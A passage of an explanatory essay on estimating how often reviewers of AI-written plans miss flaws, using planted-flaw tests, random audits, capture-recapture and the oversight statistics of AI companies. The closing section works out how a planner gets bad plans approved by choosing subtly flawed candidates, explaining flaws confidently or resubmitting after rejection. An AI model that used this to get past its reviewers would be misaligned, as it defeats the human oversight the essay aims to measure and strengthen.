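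Together, the eleven systems caught 93 errors. Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times and found that repeat runs of one model caught nothing new, so the gain came from combining different systems. Still, the systems' misses overlapped far more than chance would explain. If the systems had missed errors independently, the expected number of errors missed by all eleven would be about 0.015, but the actual number was seven.

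All seven were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and the authors' assurance that they had reported every measure. A careful reviewer would have asked about both, but no system did. Because every system missed them, adding another reviewer from the same list would not have helped. A plan that leaves out a safety check could get past reviewers in the same way, although nobody has shown that the result carries over from psychology papers.

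The 71% also depends on how Litvak chose the errors. The models caught the first errors too easily, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones, which raised the measured miss rate. Litvak spot-checked the errors but did not verify every one by hand, and spread them evenly across types without knowing how common each type is in real papers. The result also holds outside psychology. Litvak cites a University of Chicago group that injected errors into papers from eight subject areas, and the best configuration found 71.6% of them.

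Experiment proposals are closer to plans than finished papers are. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, reconstructed experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw added. The typical design ran to about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. In the main test, a model saw both versions and chose the sounder one, then chose again with the order reversed. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

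A plan reviewer usually has only one version to read, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design separately, from 0 to 100, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and no other model did better. The two formats agreed only weakly on which pairs a model got right, so skill at comparing two versions is poor evidence of skill at judging one. The remaining 31.2% is not a miss rate, because the models had no threshold for approval and could score the flawed design lower while still considering both acceptable.

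When models preferred the flawed design, they had often noticed the flaw but accepted it as standard practice, or gave the design credit for describing the flawed step openly and in detail. Claude Code's classifier made a similar mistake when it recognised a danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A planner may be more likely to get a bad step approved by explaining it confidently than by hiding it.

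Two features of the benchmark make these models look worse than they might in practice. The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders, which left the harder ones. Some of the labels were also wrong. After people with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample, the researchers estimated that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Among 79 checked pairs that three strong models had all failed, the validators considered 27 ambiguous or invalid, so about a third of these apparent shared blind spots may be due to faults in the benchmark.

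Real proposals can have several weaknesses that interact, and some design choices can't be settled without running the experiment. The benchmark leaves out these difficulties, so Ebadian and colleagues regard the accuracies they report as optimistic estimates of how reliable models would be in real oversight.

### Higher scores on narrower tasks

AI reviewers have done much better where they could test suspected flaws directly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight statistical models to predict patients' outcomes after a stroke. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies predicted too little risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at some cut-off. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could request predictions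 for any inputs it chose, but it couldn't see inside the models and wasn't told which ones were flawed.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. Each flawed model went through three audits, and the three always agreed. Astra found 23 of the flaws every time and never found the remaining one, which was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. To allow for such agreement, Liu and Yang used a standard formula for the effective sample size:

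effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, k is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. With n = 72, k = 3 and ρ = 1, the effective sample is 24. The 95% interval for the detection rate is then 80% to 99%, compared with 88% to 99% if the runs are treated as independent. Repeating the audits showed that Astra was consistent but provided no information about other flaws.

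The high detection rate came with many false alarms. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, so an organisation that rejected a model over any reported problem would have rejected nearly all the clean ones. Across all runs, a program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed the test Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of the reports that failed described real but minor features of the models, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't there.

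The task was also easier than it may sound, because the flaws were large and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24. The experiment is good evidence that an AI reviewer able to run calculations can find kinds of flaw it has been told about. It doesn't show what the same reviewer would notice in a written plan without such a list.

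In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured misses and false alarms in the same test. They studied formal verification, in which a tool proves that a program meets a written specification. The proof is of little use if the specification omits something the user asked for, or if an added rule simply asserts the desired result. They built 12 pairs of clean and defective packages, and all 24 packages passed their proofs. AI audits identified all 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean packages.

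Twelve packages of each kind are too few to establish a low error rate. The 95% interval for each result runs from 75.8% to 100%, so the miss rate could still be as high as 24%. The standard was also unusually clear, because an auditor can compare a specification with the requested behaviour point by point. Research plans and business plans seldom have such an explicit standard.

### How much checking the reviewer does

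A reviewer's miss rate also depends on how much of the material the reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs, each with nine figures drawn from three companies' financial filings, and varied how many lines of the original statements it could look up. Each flawed brief had one planted wrong figure.

With no lookups, the AI reviewer caught none of the wrong figures. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which were enough to check every figure. Lijo used 25 flawed drafts at each level, so the 32% is eight catches, with an exact confidence interval of 15% to 54%. A published miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much time or how many tool calls the reviewer had.

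The planted errors that were easiest to catch were those in which Lijo replaced a figure with another company's. The same number then appeared twice in the brief, so the reviewer could see that something was wrong before looking anything up. When it had at least one lookup, it caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A budget edit that leaves the old total in place three pages later has the same problem, since a reviewer can see the inconsistency in the document itself.

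Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI model that wrote the drafts made no natural errors in 140 briefs. Better planners make fewer real flaws, which makes it harder to learn whether planted flaws resemble real ones.

### Missing rare flaws

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

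Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same pattern among radiologists (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). They slipped known cancers into the routine work of a breast-screening practice, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cases. Radiologists missed only 12% of the same cases in a separate session where half of the patients had cancer. They knew that this session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

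Suppose the same gap held for plan review. An organisation tests its reviewer on a batch in which half of the plans are flawed, and measures a miss rate of 12%. If the reviewer then sees 10,000 plans in daily work, of which 1% are bad, the organisation would expect 12 bad approvals but get 30. Nobody has measured the size of the effect for plans, which people read and discuss over minutes or hours instead of scanning in seconds. The screening study's method can still be used for plans, because an organisation can also add planted plans to the reviewer's ordinary workload a few at a time.

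An AI reviewer that handles each document in a separate session can't learn from a long run of clean documents, but it can still respond to what it is told about the planner. In a second experiment, Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made an error in 3% of briefs, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Twelve of the 40 drafts contained an error, and nine of those errors remained in the finished briefs (22.5% of all briefs). No errors remained when the reviewer knew the true rate, so the false track record raised the miss rate from 0% to 75%.

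Lijo's reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from not looking. Human searchers, by contrast, can look straight at a rare target and not see it. The reviewer's instructions also gave it a reason to skip the check, because they set the time for a lookup at three minutes and the time lost to an undetected error at ten hours. With those values, checking all nine figures is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The stated rate was 3%, so the sensible choice was to check nothing. A warning to treat claims about the track record as unverified hardly helped, and wrong figures remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

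Lijo points out that the experiment doesn't test the human prevalence effect. It does imply that if an AI reviewer's daily instructions describe the planner as reliable, the tester should leave that description in during the test.

### Knowing that a flaw may be there

Reviewers who suspect a test can search for a flaw they believe is there, instead of deciding whether a plan is good enough. Ebadian and colleagues measured something close to this on 896 of their harder pairs of designs. They told two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that one design in each pair contained a flaw. Both models then identified the sounder design more often, and telling them the type of flaw helped further. An AI reviewer that recognises a planted-flaw test can infer the first of these hints, that a flaw is present.

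Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted-flaw tests probably overstate detection, but they give no correction factor for a plan reviewer's score.

Reviewers who know they are being tested don't always perform better than usual. The BMJ reviewers had agreed to take part in a study, and they still missed about two thirds of the major errors. People in a simulation may take less care than they would at work, because nothing depends on the outcome. The physicians who sent flawed drafts to imaginary patients might have read more closely if the patients had been real. A covert test in the ordinary workflow avoids both the extra care people may take when they know they are being tested and the reduced care they may take in a simulation, so the screening study is more persuasive than most of the others.

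### The untested reviewers at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose that AI companies report two measures based on planted flaws. The first is the miss rate of the whole review process, including both AI monitors and human reviewers. The second covers major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to begin a large training run or deploy a new model. Testers would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and record the share that people override. If overriding a proposal means rejecting it, this share is 1 − m for human review of AI plans, a quantity that none of the experiments above measured.

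According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody had published a planted-flaw test of these companies' human reviewers by November 2026. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the human review step in its monitoring, or the AI summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Those reviewers see very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that 0.001% to 0.01% of work sessions by its internal coding agents went to review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. Automated filters and summaries then reduce these to about 50 that people read, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and about one in every one to two million overall.

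So few cases reach a person that the first proposed measure would provide almost no information about human reviewers. A tester could plant thousands of flaws across all agent activity without any reaching a human reviewer, and the result would mostly reflect how well the monitors and filters work. To measure how well the people perform, a tester would also have to plant flaws among the cases they read.

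This work also differs from plan review in its timing. Anthropic's reviewers read transcripts after agents have done the work, usually within a week, so they can't stop a bad action by rejecting it. Even a prompt review may come too late to prevent harm. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The second proposed measure fits plan review better because it covers decisions people make before anything happens.

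Testing human reviewers is also slow because they review so few cases. To rule out a miss rate of 5% or more, a tester needs to see them catch 59 planted flaws in a row. If the tester replaced one of Anthropic's 50 weekly cases with a planted flaw each week, that would take more than a year.

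## Auditing a random sample of approved plans

An auditor who checks a random sample of approved plans can estimate q, the share of all approved plans that are bad. Any flaws in these plans arose in ordinary work, so the auditor doesn't have to show that planted flaws resemble real ones.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose an auditor checks 400 approved plans and finds 8 bad ones. The estimate of q is 2%, and its exact binomial 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 3.9%. In the table, the estimate stays at 2% and the size of the audit changes.

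| Plans audited | Bad plans found | Exact 95% interval for q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 1.4% to 2.8% |

The relative precision depends mainly on how many bad plans the auditor finds, so when q is low, the auditor has to check more plans to reach the same relative precision. These intervals assume the sample is a small part of all approved plans. An auditor who checks 400 out of 830 can calculate a narrower interval.

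Often the auditor finds nothing wrong. If a share q of approved plans is bad, the chance that n randomly drawn plans are all good is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean audits, q could still be 3%, and after 300 it could still be 1%. The same calculation gives the 299 catches needed to rule out a 1% miss rate in a planted-flaw test. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, with an upper limit near 3.7/n.

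An audit can find no bad plans even when reviewers have approved many. If an organisation approves 100,000 plans a year and audits 3,000 without finding a bad one, the upper limit on the share of approved plans that are bad is 0.1%, or 100 plans a year.

### Auditing rejected plans as well

To get from q to the miss rate m, the auditor also needs a random sample of the plans that the reviewer rejected. Let A be the number of approved plans, R the number of rejected plans and r the share of rejected plans that are bad. Then

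m = Aq / (Aq + Rr)

Suppose a reviewer approved 8,000 of 10,000 plans. The auditor finds 8 bad plans in a sample of 400 approved ones, which implies about 160 bad approvals in total. In a sample of 100 rejected plans, the auditor finds 40 that deserved rejection, which implies about 800 correct rejections. The estimated miss rate is then 160/960, or about 17%.

Most of the uncertainty in m comes from the approved plans. Varying q across its interval, with the 800 held fixed, gives values of m from 8% to 28%. If we instead vary the share of rejected plans that are bad across its interval (30% to 50%), m ranges only from 14% to 21%. An organisation with time for a few more audits would learn more by auditing approved plans, even though it has already audited four times as many approved plans as rejected ones.

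The auditor should see approved and rejected plans mixed together, without the reviewer's verdicts. Someone who knows that a colleague rejected a plan will tend to look for a reason and find one. When the reviewer rejects a plan and then approves the planner's revision, counting each submission as a separate plan keeps the formula valid.

### Samples that favour risky plans

An organisation can audit its riskiest plans more often than its routine ones and still estimate q, provided that every plan has a known chance of selection above zero. The auditor weights each audited plan by the number of plans it stands for.

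Suppose 400 of the 8,000 approved plans are high-risk and 7,600 are routine, and the auditor checks 200 of each.

| Group | Approved | Audited | Bad plans found | Weight | Estimated bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 400 | 200 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Routine | 7,600 | 200 | 2 | 38 | 76 |

The unweighted result is 14 bad plans out of 400, or 3.5%, while the weighted estimate is 100 out of 8,000, or 1.25%. One more bad routine plan in the sample would add 38 to the estimated total, so the weighted estimate is less stable than it looks. Oversampling the risky plans improves the estimate for that group but makes the overall estimate worse.

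Weighting can't help with plans that had no chance of selection. This limit applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks for testing AI models, in which automated tests decide whether a model has solved each task. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later audit of 138 of those tasks. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. Serious faults were found in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

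The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so faulty tasks were more likely to be among the 138. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so the rate for the full set could be anywhere from 16%, if the other 362 were all sound, to 89%, if they were all faulty. Auditing a random sample of the other 362 would have narrowed that range. If 6 out of 60 had turned out faulty, for example, the weighted estimate for the full set would have been about 24%.

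Auditing only the tasks that models fail also misses tests that are too lenient, because models pass them with wrong solutions and the tasks never look suspicious. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, and lenient tests were the most common problem. That was one person's judgement of a different benchmark, but an organisation that audits only the plans that went wrong will likewise miss flawed plans that caused no visible failure.

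### Drawing the sample after approval

The main advantage of a random audit is that it needs no assumption about how the planner chose its plans. If a planner writes a hundred candidates and submits the one most likely to be approved, the population of approved plans changes, but a random sample still represents it. By contrast, applying a miss rate from planted flaws to the planner's own submissions requires an argument that the rate carries over. The planner's choice may also favour flaws that auditors miss, which random sampling does not correct. The estimate applies only to the planner and period sampled.

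The estimate from a random sample holds only if nobody can predict which plans the auditor will check. Election officials in several American states face the same problem in risk-limiting audits, which test whether machines reported the right winner. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that this procedure leaves a wrong result in place.

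In one form of the audit, officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. The election office has to finalize its full list of records before anyone knows which ballots are in the sample. Otherwise, someone with access to the records could leave the sampled ones correct and alter any number of the others without the auditors finding a discrepancy. In Colorado, which held the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017, counties submit their records before officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the seed for the random draw.

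The organisation should first fix the list of approved plans, including the exact version and supporting material that the reviewer saw for each. It should then draw the sample using a random number that neither the planner nor the reviewer could have known in advance. They may know that 5% of plans will be audited, but not which ones. Otherwise, the planner can submit sound plans for those slots and the reviewer can read them with special care, which will make the measured q too low.

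Election audits also require more sampling when the evidence is weak and, if necessary, a full count. An organisation that tolerates a q of at most 1% could likewise recheck every approved plan when its sample can't rule out a higher rate. It would need a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data, because someone who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, and stops as soon as the result is acceptable, will wrongly pass the review more than 5% of the time.

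The comparison with elections applies to the procedure but not to its accuracy. Two auditors will often disagree about the same plan, while people reading the same paper ballot nearly always agree.

### When the auditor misses flaws too

An auditor who overlooks bad plans will report a q that is too low. In the audit that found 8 bad plans among 400, the apparent rate is 2%. If the auditor catches only half of the bad plans, the sample contained about 16 and q is about 4%.

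The organisation can plant flaws to measure how often the auditor catches them, but if the planted flaws are easier to catch than real ones, the resulting estimate will be too low. For example, if the auditor catches 90% of a set of easy planted flaws, dividing 2% by 0.9 gives 2.2%, little more than half the true figure.

An auditor tends to catch a smaller share of bad plans in an audit than among bad plans in general, because the reviewer has already removed the easy cases. Suppose 80 of 100 bad plans have obvious flaws and 20 have subtle ones, and the reviewer catches all of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones. An auditor who catches every obvious flaw and half of the subtle ones would find 90 of the 100 bad plans, but only 10 of the 20 that reach the audit. Correcting the audit result for missed flaws requires the 50% rate, so a fair test of the auditor uses flawed plans that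 a reviewer has already approved.

Auditors also raise false alarms. Let t be the share of bad approved plans that the auditor catches, f the share of good ones that the auditor wrongly calls bad, and p the share of the whole sample that the auditor calls bad. Then p = qt + (1 − q)f, and solving for q gives

q = (p − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The table applies it to an audit with p = 2%.

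| Catch rate t | False alarm rate f | Corrected q |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.1% |

When q is low, even a small false alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate. In the fourth row, about four of the eight plans reported as bad are good. If f were 3%, the formula would give a negative number, because the auditor reported fewer bad plans than false alarms alone should have produced. Having a second person check every reported flaw can bring f close to zero.

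The correction is also only as precise as the estimate of t. If the auditor caught 20 of 40 planted flaws, the exact 95% interval for t runs from 34% to 66%. Even with no uncertainty in the 2%, the corrected q could range from 3.0% to 5.9%.

False alarms are a particular concern when the auditor is an AI system. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 73 programming tasks, each with a set of checks that decide whether a repaired program is correct. An AI audit called 20 of these sets too strict. Three people then judged 40 of the 73 sets without seeing the AI's verdicts. The AI had objected to 11 of those 40, and none of the three people agreed with any of its objections. Most of them did find one set too strict, but the AI had not objected to that one. Two runs of the AI audit had agreed on 91% of their judgements, so an auditor can be consistent and still be wrong.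 One of the three people had helped write the checks, which weakens the result somewhat.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, reduced false alarms by using one step to propose specific errors in a mathematical solution and another to decide whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate it. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. On research-level problems, it rejected 58% of invalid solutions, compared with 36% when the same model voted several times on the whole solution. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's ability.

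An auditor with those rates would still do a poor job without human help. If 16 of 400 approved plans were bad, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 19 good plans. People would have to examine all 28 flagged plans before reporting a value for q.

The same system reported mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. This shows that a second check can find much that a first one missed. It doesn't mean that q is 100%, because a paper can contain a mistake and still be sound overall, and the 11 preprints were a demonstration, not a random sample.

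### The errors in FrontierMath

Audits of FrontierMath suggest that a random sample can be very misleading when auditors miss most of the errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians review each problem before it enters the set, so the published problems correspond to approved plans.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7% and assumed 10% to be safe. Epoch then used AI to help check the whole set. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems,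 though people had not finished reviewing the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, with 135 corrected and another 12 removed.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If 42% of problems had errors, even a random subsample of 20 would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing at most one faulty problem. If the figures are comparable, the second reviewers caught roughly one in every six to eight faulty problems.

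The two figures may not be fully comparable. Epoch added problems after the first estimate, including the hardest group, and the 42% may include smaller errors than the second reviewers were counting. But if the comparison is even roughly right, the usual correction would have left the first estimate far too low, since assuming a 90% catch rate would have raised it only from 5% to 5.6%. Mathematics problems also have definite answers, which plans usually lack, so there is no reason to expect auditors of plans to do better.

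### Estimating the total from two auditors

Two auditors who check the same plans separately can estimate how many bad plans they both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

If the first auditor finds x₁ bad plans, the second finds x₂ and both find y of the same ones, the estimated total is

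N = x₁x₂ / y

Suppose the first auditor finds 8 bad plans in the sample of 400 and the second finds 10, with 5 in common. The first auditor found 5 of the second auditor's 10, so the first auditor's estimated catch rate is 50%, and the estimated total is 8 / 0.5 = 16 bad plans. That puts the estimate of q at 16 / 400 = 4%. Together the auditors found 13 bad plans, so they both missed about 3. The formula is the same as the one for planted flaws, with the second auditor's discoveries taking the place of the planted flaws.

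The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. If the auditors had agreed on 4 plans, the estimate would have been 20, and with 6 it would have been 13.

The method assumes that the auditors work independently and that all bad plans are equally easy to find. When some are easier, both auditors tend to find the same ones, which increases the denominator, y, and makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 40 bad plans, and each auditor has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each auditor finds 18, with 13 in common, and the formula gives about 25 instead of 40.

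A shared blind spot is the extreme case. If neither auditor can ever find a certain kind of flaw, plans with that flaw add nothing to x₁, x₂ or y, so the estimate is the same whether there are 5 of them or 500. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers on psychology papers, all eleven systems missed the same seven errors. An estimate based on any two of those systems would have left out those errors. The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one auditor checks only budgets and the other only safety, because they will rarely find the same flaws.

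Software researchers have tested the method on documents whose defects they already knew. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used inspections by professionals at NASA of software requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground-support systems. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be far too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough.

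For four or more inspectors, they recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others and uses a jackknife estimator. In its simplest form, the estimate is D + f₁(k − 1)/k, where D is the number of different defects found, f₁ is the number that only one inspector found, and k is the number of inspectors. In the example with 40 bad plans, two auditors would find 23 different ones, including 10 that only one of them found. The estimate would be 28, which is closer than 25 but still far too low.

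*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) later reached the same conclusions about small teams. It also tried correcting new estimates by the average error of past ones, but this did not work reliably. The paper mentions an alternative from other research that takes much less effort, which is to ask inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. Those guesses had a median error of zero, so they were too high about as often as too low, but any single guess could be well off.

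Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, called capture-recapture too unreliable for practical use, partly because users can't tell when an estimate is badly wrong. Even a whole team can miss most defects. In one inspection in the NASA experiments, at least six professionals with about two hours each found 6 of 18 defects between them. A year later, another team found all 15 defects in a revised version of the same document.

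These studies counted many defects within one document, while an audit of plans counts a few bad plans among hundreds. The error should be in the same direction for plans, because the direction follows from the formula, but its size may differ. An organisation with two auditors can treat the capture-recapture estimate as a rough minimum if both looked for the same kinds of flaw.

### Waiting for flaws to come to light

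Organisations can also count the flaws that appear after approval. Padberg approximated the true number of defects in a document this way, adding those found in later development and maintenance to those found in inspection. He suggested that defects which never show up in use can be ignored. That is reasonable for many software defects but dangerous for a plan whose flaw matters only in a rare emergency, because years without trouble are weak evidence that the plan is sound.

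Chan and colleagues describe what AI companies would need to record for each sampled piece of AI-generated work:

- what kind of human review it received, and how much AI helped with that review
- each defect and its severity
- whether the defect came to light during review, after review but before use, or in use

They would draw random samples of code changes, data analyses and logs of monitored training runs, and report how common defects were and how long they took to surface. They warn that later checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make AI work appear to have fewer defects than it does. Comparing levels of review is also difficult because people tend to give the riskiest work the most review, so heavily reviewed work can have more defects even if the review helps.

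Recent approvals look better than old ones because their flaws have had less time to appear. If half of all flaws surface within six months, plans approved six months ago will seem to have half their true flaw rate. A fair comparison measures each group at the same age. Anyone who only waits for errors to turn up can also miss most of them. In October 2025, Epoch AI was collecting errors in FrontierMath as it found them and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Eight months later, the systematic check led to changes in 42% of problems.

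Breast-screening programmes have long done this kind of audit. Doctors call a breast cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening appointment. Radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram to see whether the cancer was visible. They may find nothing, faint signs that few readers would have acted on, or a clear sign that the first reader missed. Radiologists often class roughly a fifth to a third of interval cancers as missed, though the figure varies with how they do the review.

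The classification greatly affects the miss rate. Suppose a programme detects 700 cancers by screening and 300 more appear as interval cancers. If all 300 count as misses, the miss rate is 30%. If rereading shows that only 75 were visible at the time, the miss rate is 75/775, or about 10%. The other 225 were absent or undetectable when the reader cleared the images. Similarly, a plan can fail because circumstances changed after a reviewer correctly approved it.

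Radiologists who know that a cancer developed, and where, find it more easily on the earlier mammogram and judge the first reader more harshly. This hindsight bias makes the miss rate look higher. Programmes can reduce it by mixing the earlier mammograms with normal ones and not telling readers which are which. Readers then classify fewer cancers as missed.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge decisions. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists read case histories that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. They were less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Auditors should therefore see only what the reviewer could have seen, and the sample should include plans that succeeded as well as ones that failed.

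### Auditing before or after execution

An audit done after plans have been carried out can measure irreversible harm but can't prevent it. If the audit finds that 4% of last year's 8,000 approved plans were bad, then 320 bad plans have already gone ahead. The organisation can still use the result to improve its review or restrict the planner, but this helps only with later plans.

Auditing between approval and execution can prevent harm only from the plans in the sample. If the auditor checks 400 of the 8,000 approved plans and catches half of the bad ones in that sample, the audit stops 8 bad plans and lets 312 go ahead. The organisation must also hold back all 8,000 until it has drawn the sample, or the planner will learn which plans are being audited.

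Every plan that can't be undone therefore needs a second full check before execution. The organisation then depends on the auditor's catch rate both to stop bad plans and to estimate how many got through.

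## Why the miss rate rises when a planner chooses among plans

A miss rate is an average over many bad plans, and a planner that chooses what to submit need not submit an average one. Suppose that nine in ten of a planner's bad plans contain an obvious flaw and have a pass probability of 10%. The other one in ten contains a subtle flaw and has a pass probability of 90%. The miss rate is

m = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

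If the planner submits only the bad plans with subtle flaws, the reviewer approves 90% of them. The reviewer is no worse than before, and a planted-flaw test on ordinary plans would still give a miss rate of 18%.

The argument that selection raises the miss rate has three premises: bad plans differ in how likely they are to pass review, the planner has several candidates, and its choice is related to what the reviewer will approve. If any of these is false, selection does not change the miss rate.

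### Bad plans differ in how easily they pass

A second, independent review shows whether some bad plans are more likely to pass than others. If every bad plan had the same 18% chance of passing, those that passed the first review would pass the second 18% of the time. In the example, they pass it 50% of the time. Of 1,000 bad plans, the first reviewer approves 90 of the 900 with obvious flaws and 90 of the 100 with subtle flaws. A second reviewer with the same pass probabilities approves 9 of the 90 with obvious flaws and 81 of the 90 with subtle flaws, which is half of the 180 plans that passed the first review.

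In general, let p be the pass probability of a bad plan picked at random. The chance that it passes one review is the average of p, written E[p], which is m. The chance that it passes two independent reviews is E[p²]. Among bad plans that passed once, the share that pass again is therefore E[p²]/E[p]. Because E[p²] equals the variance of p plus the square of its mean,

E[p²] / E[p] = mean + variance / mean

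The variance in the example is 0.09 − 0.18² = 0.0576, so the result is 0.18 + 0.0576/0.18 = 0.5.

An organisation can use this formula on its own reviewers by taking the planted-flaw plans that one reviewer approved, sending them to a second reviewer of the same kind, and comparing the two approval rates. A large gap means some bad plans are much easier to pass than others. The gap doesn't show how likely the easiest ones are to pass, because many different distributions of pass probability have the same mean and variance.

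The premise that pass probabilities vary seems to fit AI reviewers well. In Liu and Yang's repeated audits, Astra either found a given flaw every time or never did, so the pass probabilities were close to 0 or 1. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Plans are longer than mathematics answers and can go wrong in more places, so their pass probabilities may vary in a different way, but it would be surprising if they didn't vary at all.

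Adding reviewers can widen the gap between the miss rate on ordinary plans and the miss rate on plans chosen for their subtle flaws. Suppose three independent reviewers vote on each plan and the majority decides. A plan with an obvious flaw now passes 2.8% of the time, and one with a subtle flaw passes 97.2%. The miss rate on ordinary plans falls from 18% to about 12%, while the rate for a planner that submits only subtly flawed plans rises from 90% to 97%. Requiring all three reviewers to approve lowers both rates, to 7% and 73%, but a good plan with a 90% chance of approval at each review would also pass only 73% of the time.

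### How much a choice of candidates adds

Now suppose a planner has only bad candidates for a task, knows their pass probabilities and submits the one most likely to pass. With n candidates, the chance that none has a subtle flaw is 0.9ⁿ. In that case, the planner has to submit an obviously flawed plan, which passes 10% of the time. Otherwise, it submits a subtly flawed plan, which passes 90% of the time. The miss rate is therefore 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 62% for 10 candidates and 87% for 30.

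A planner can also get a bad plan approved without knowing anything about the reviewer, by trying again after each rejection. If it submits a new bad plan each time and the miss rate is m, the chance that at least one of n plans passes is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. If it resubmits the same plan to a fresh reviewer each time, the chance is lower, because a plan that has already failed probably has an obvious flaw.

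| n | Best of n bad plans, one review | Up to n new bad plans | The same bad plan, up to n times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 32% | 45% | 34% |
| 10 | 62% | 86% | 69% |
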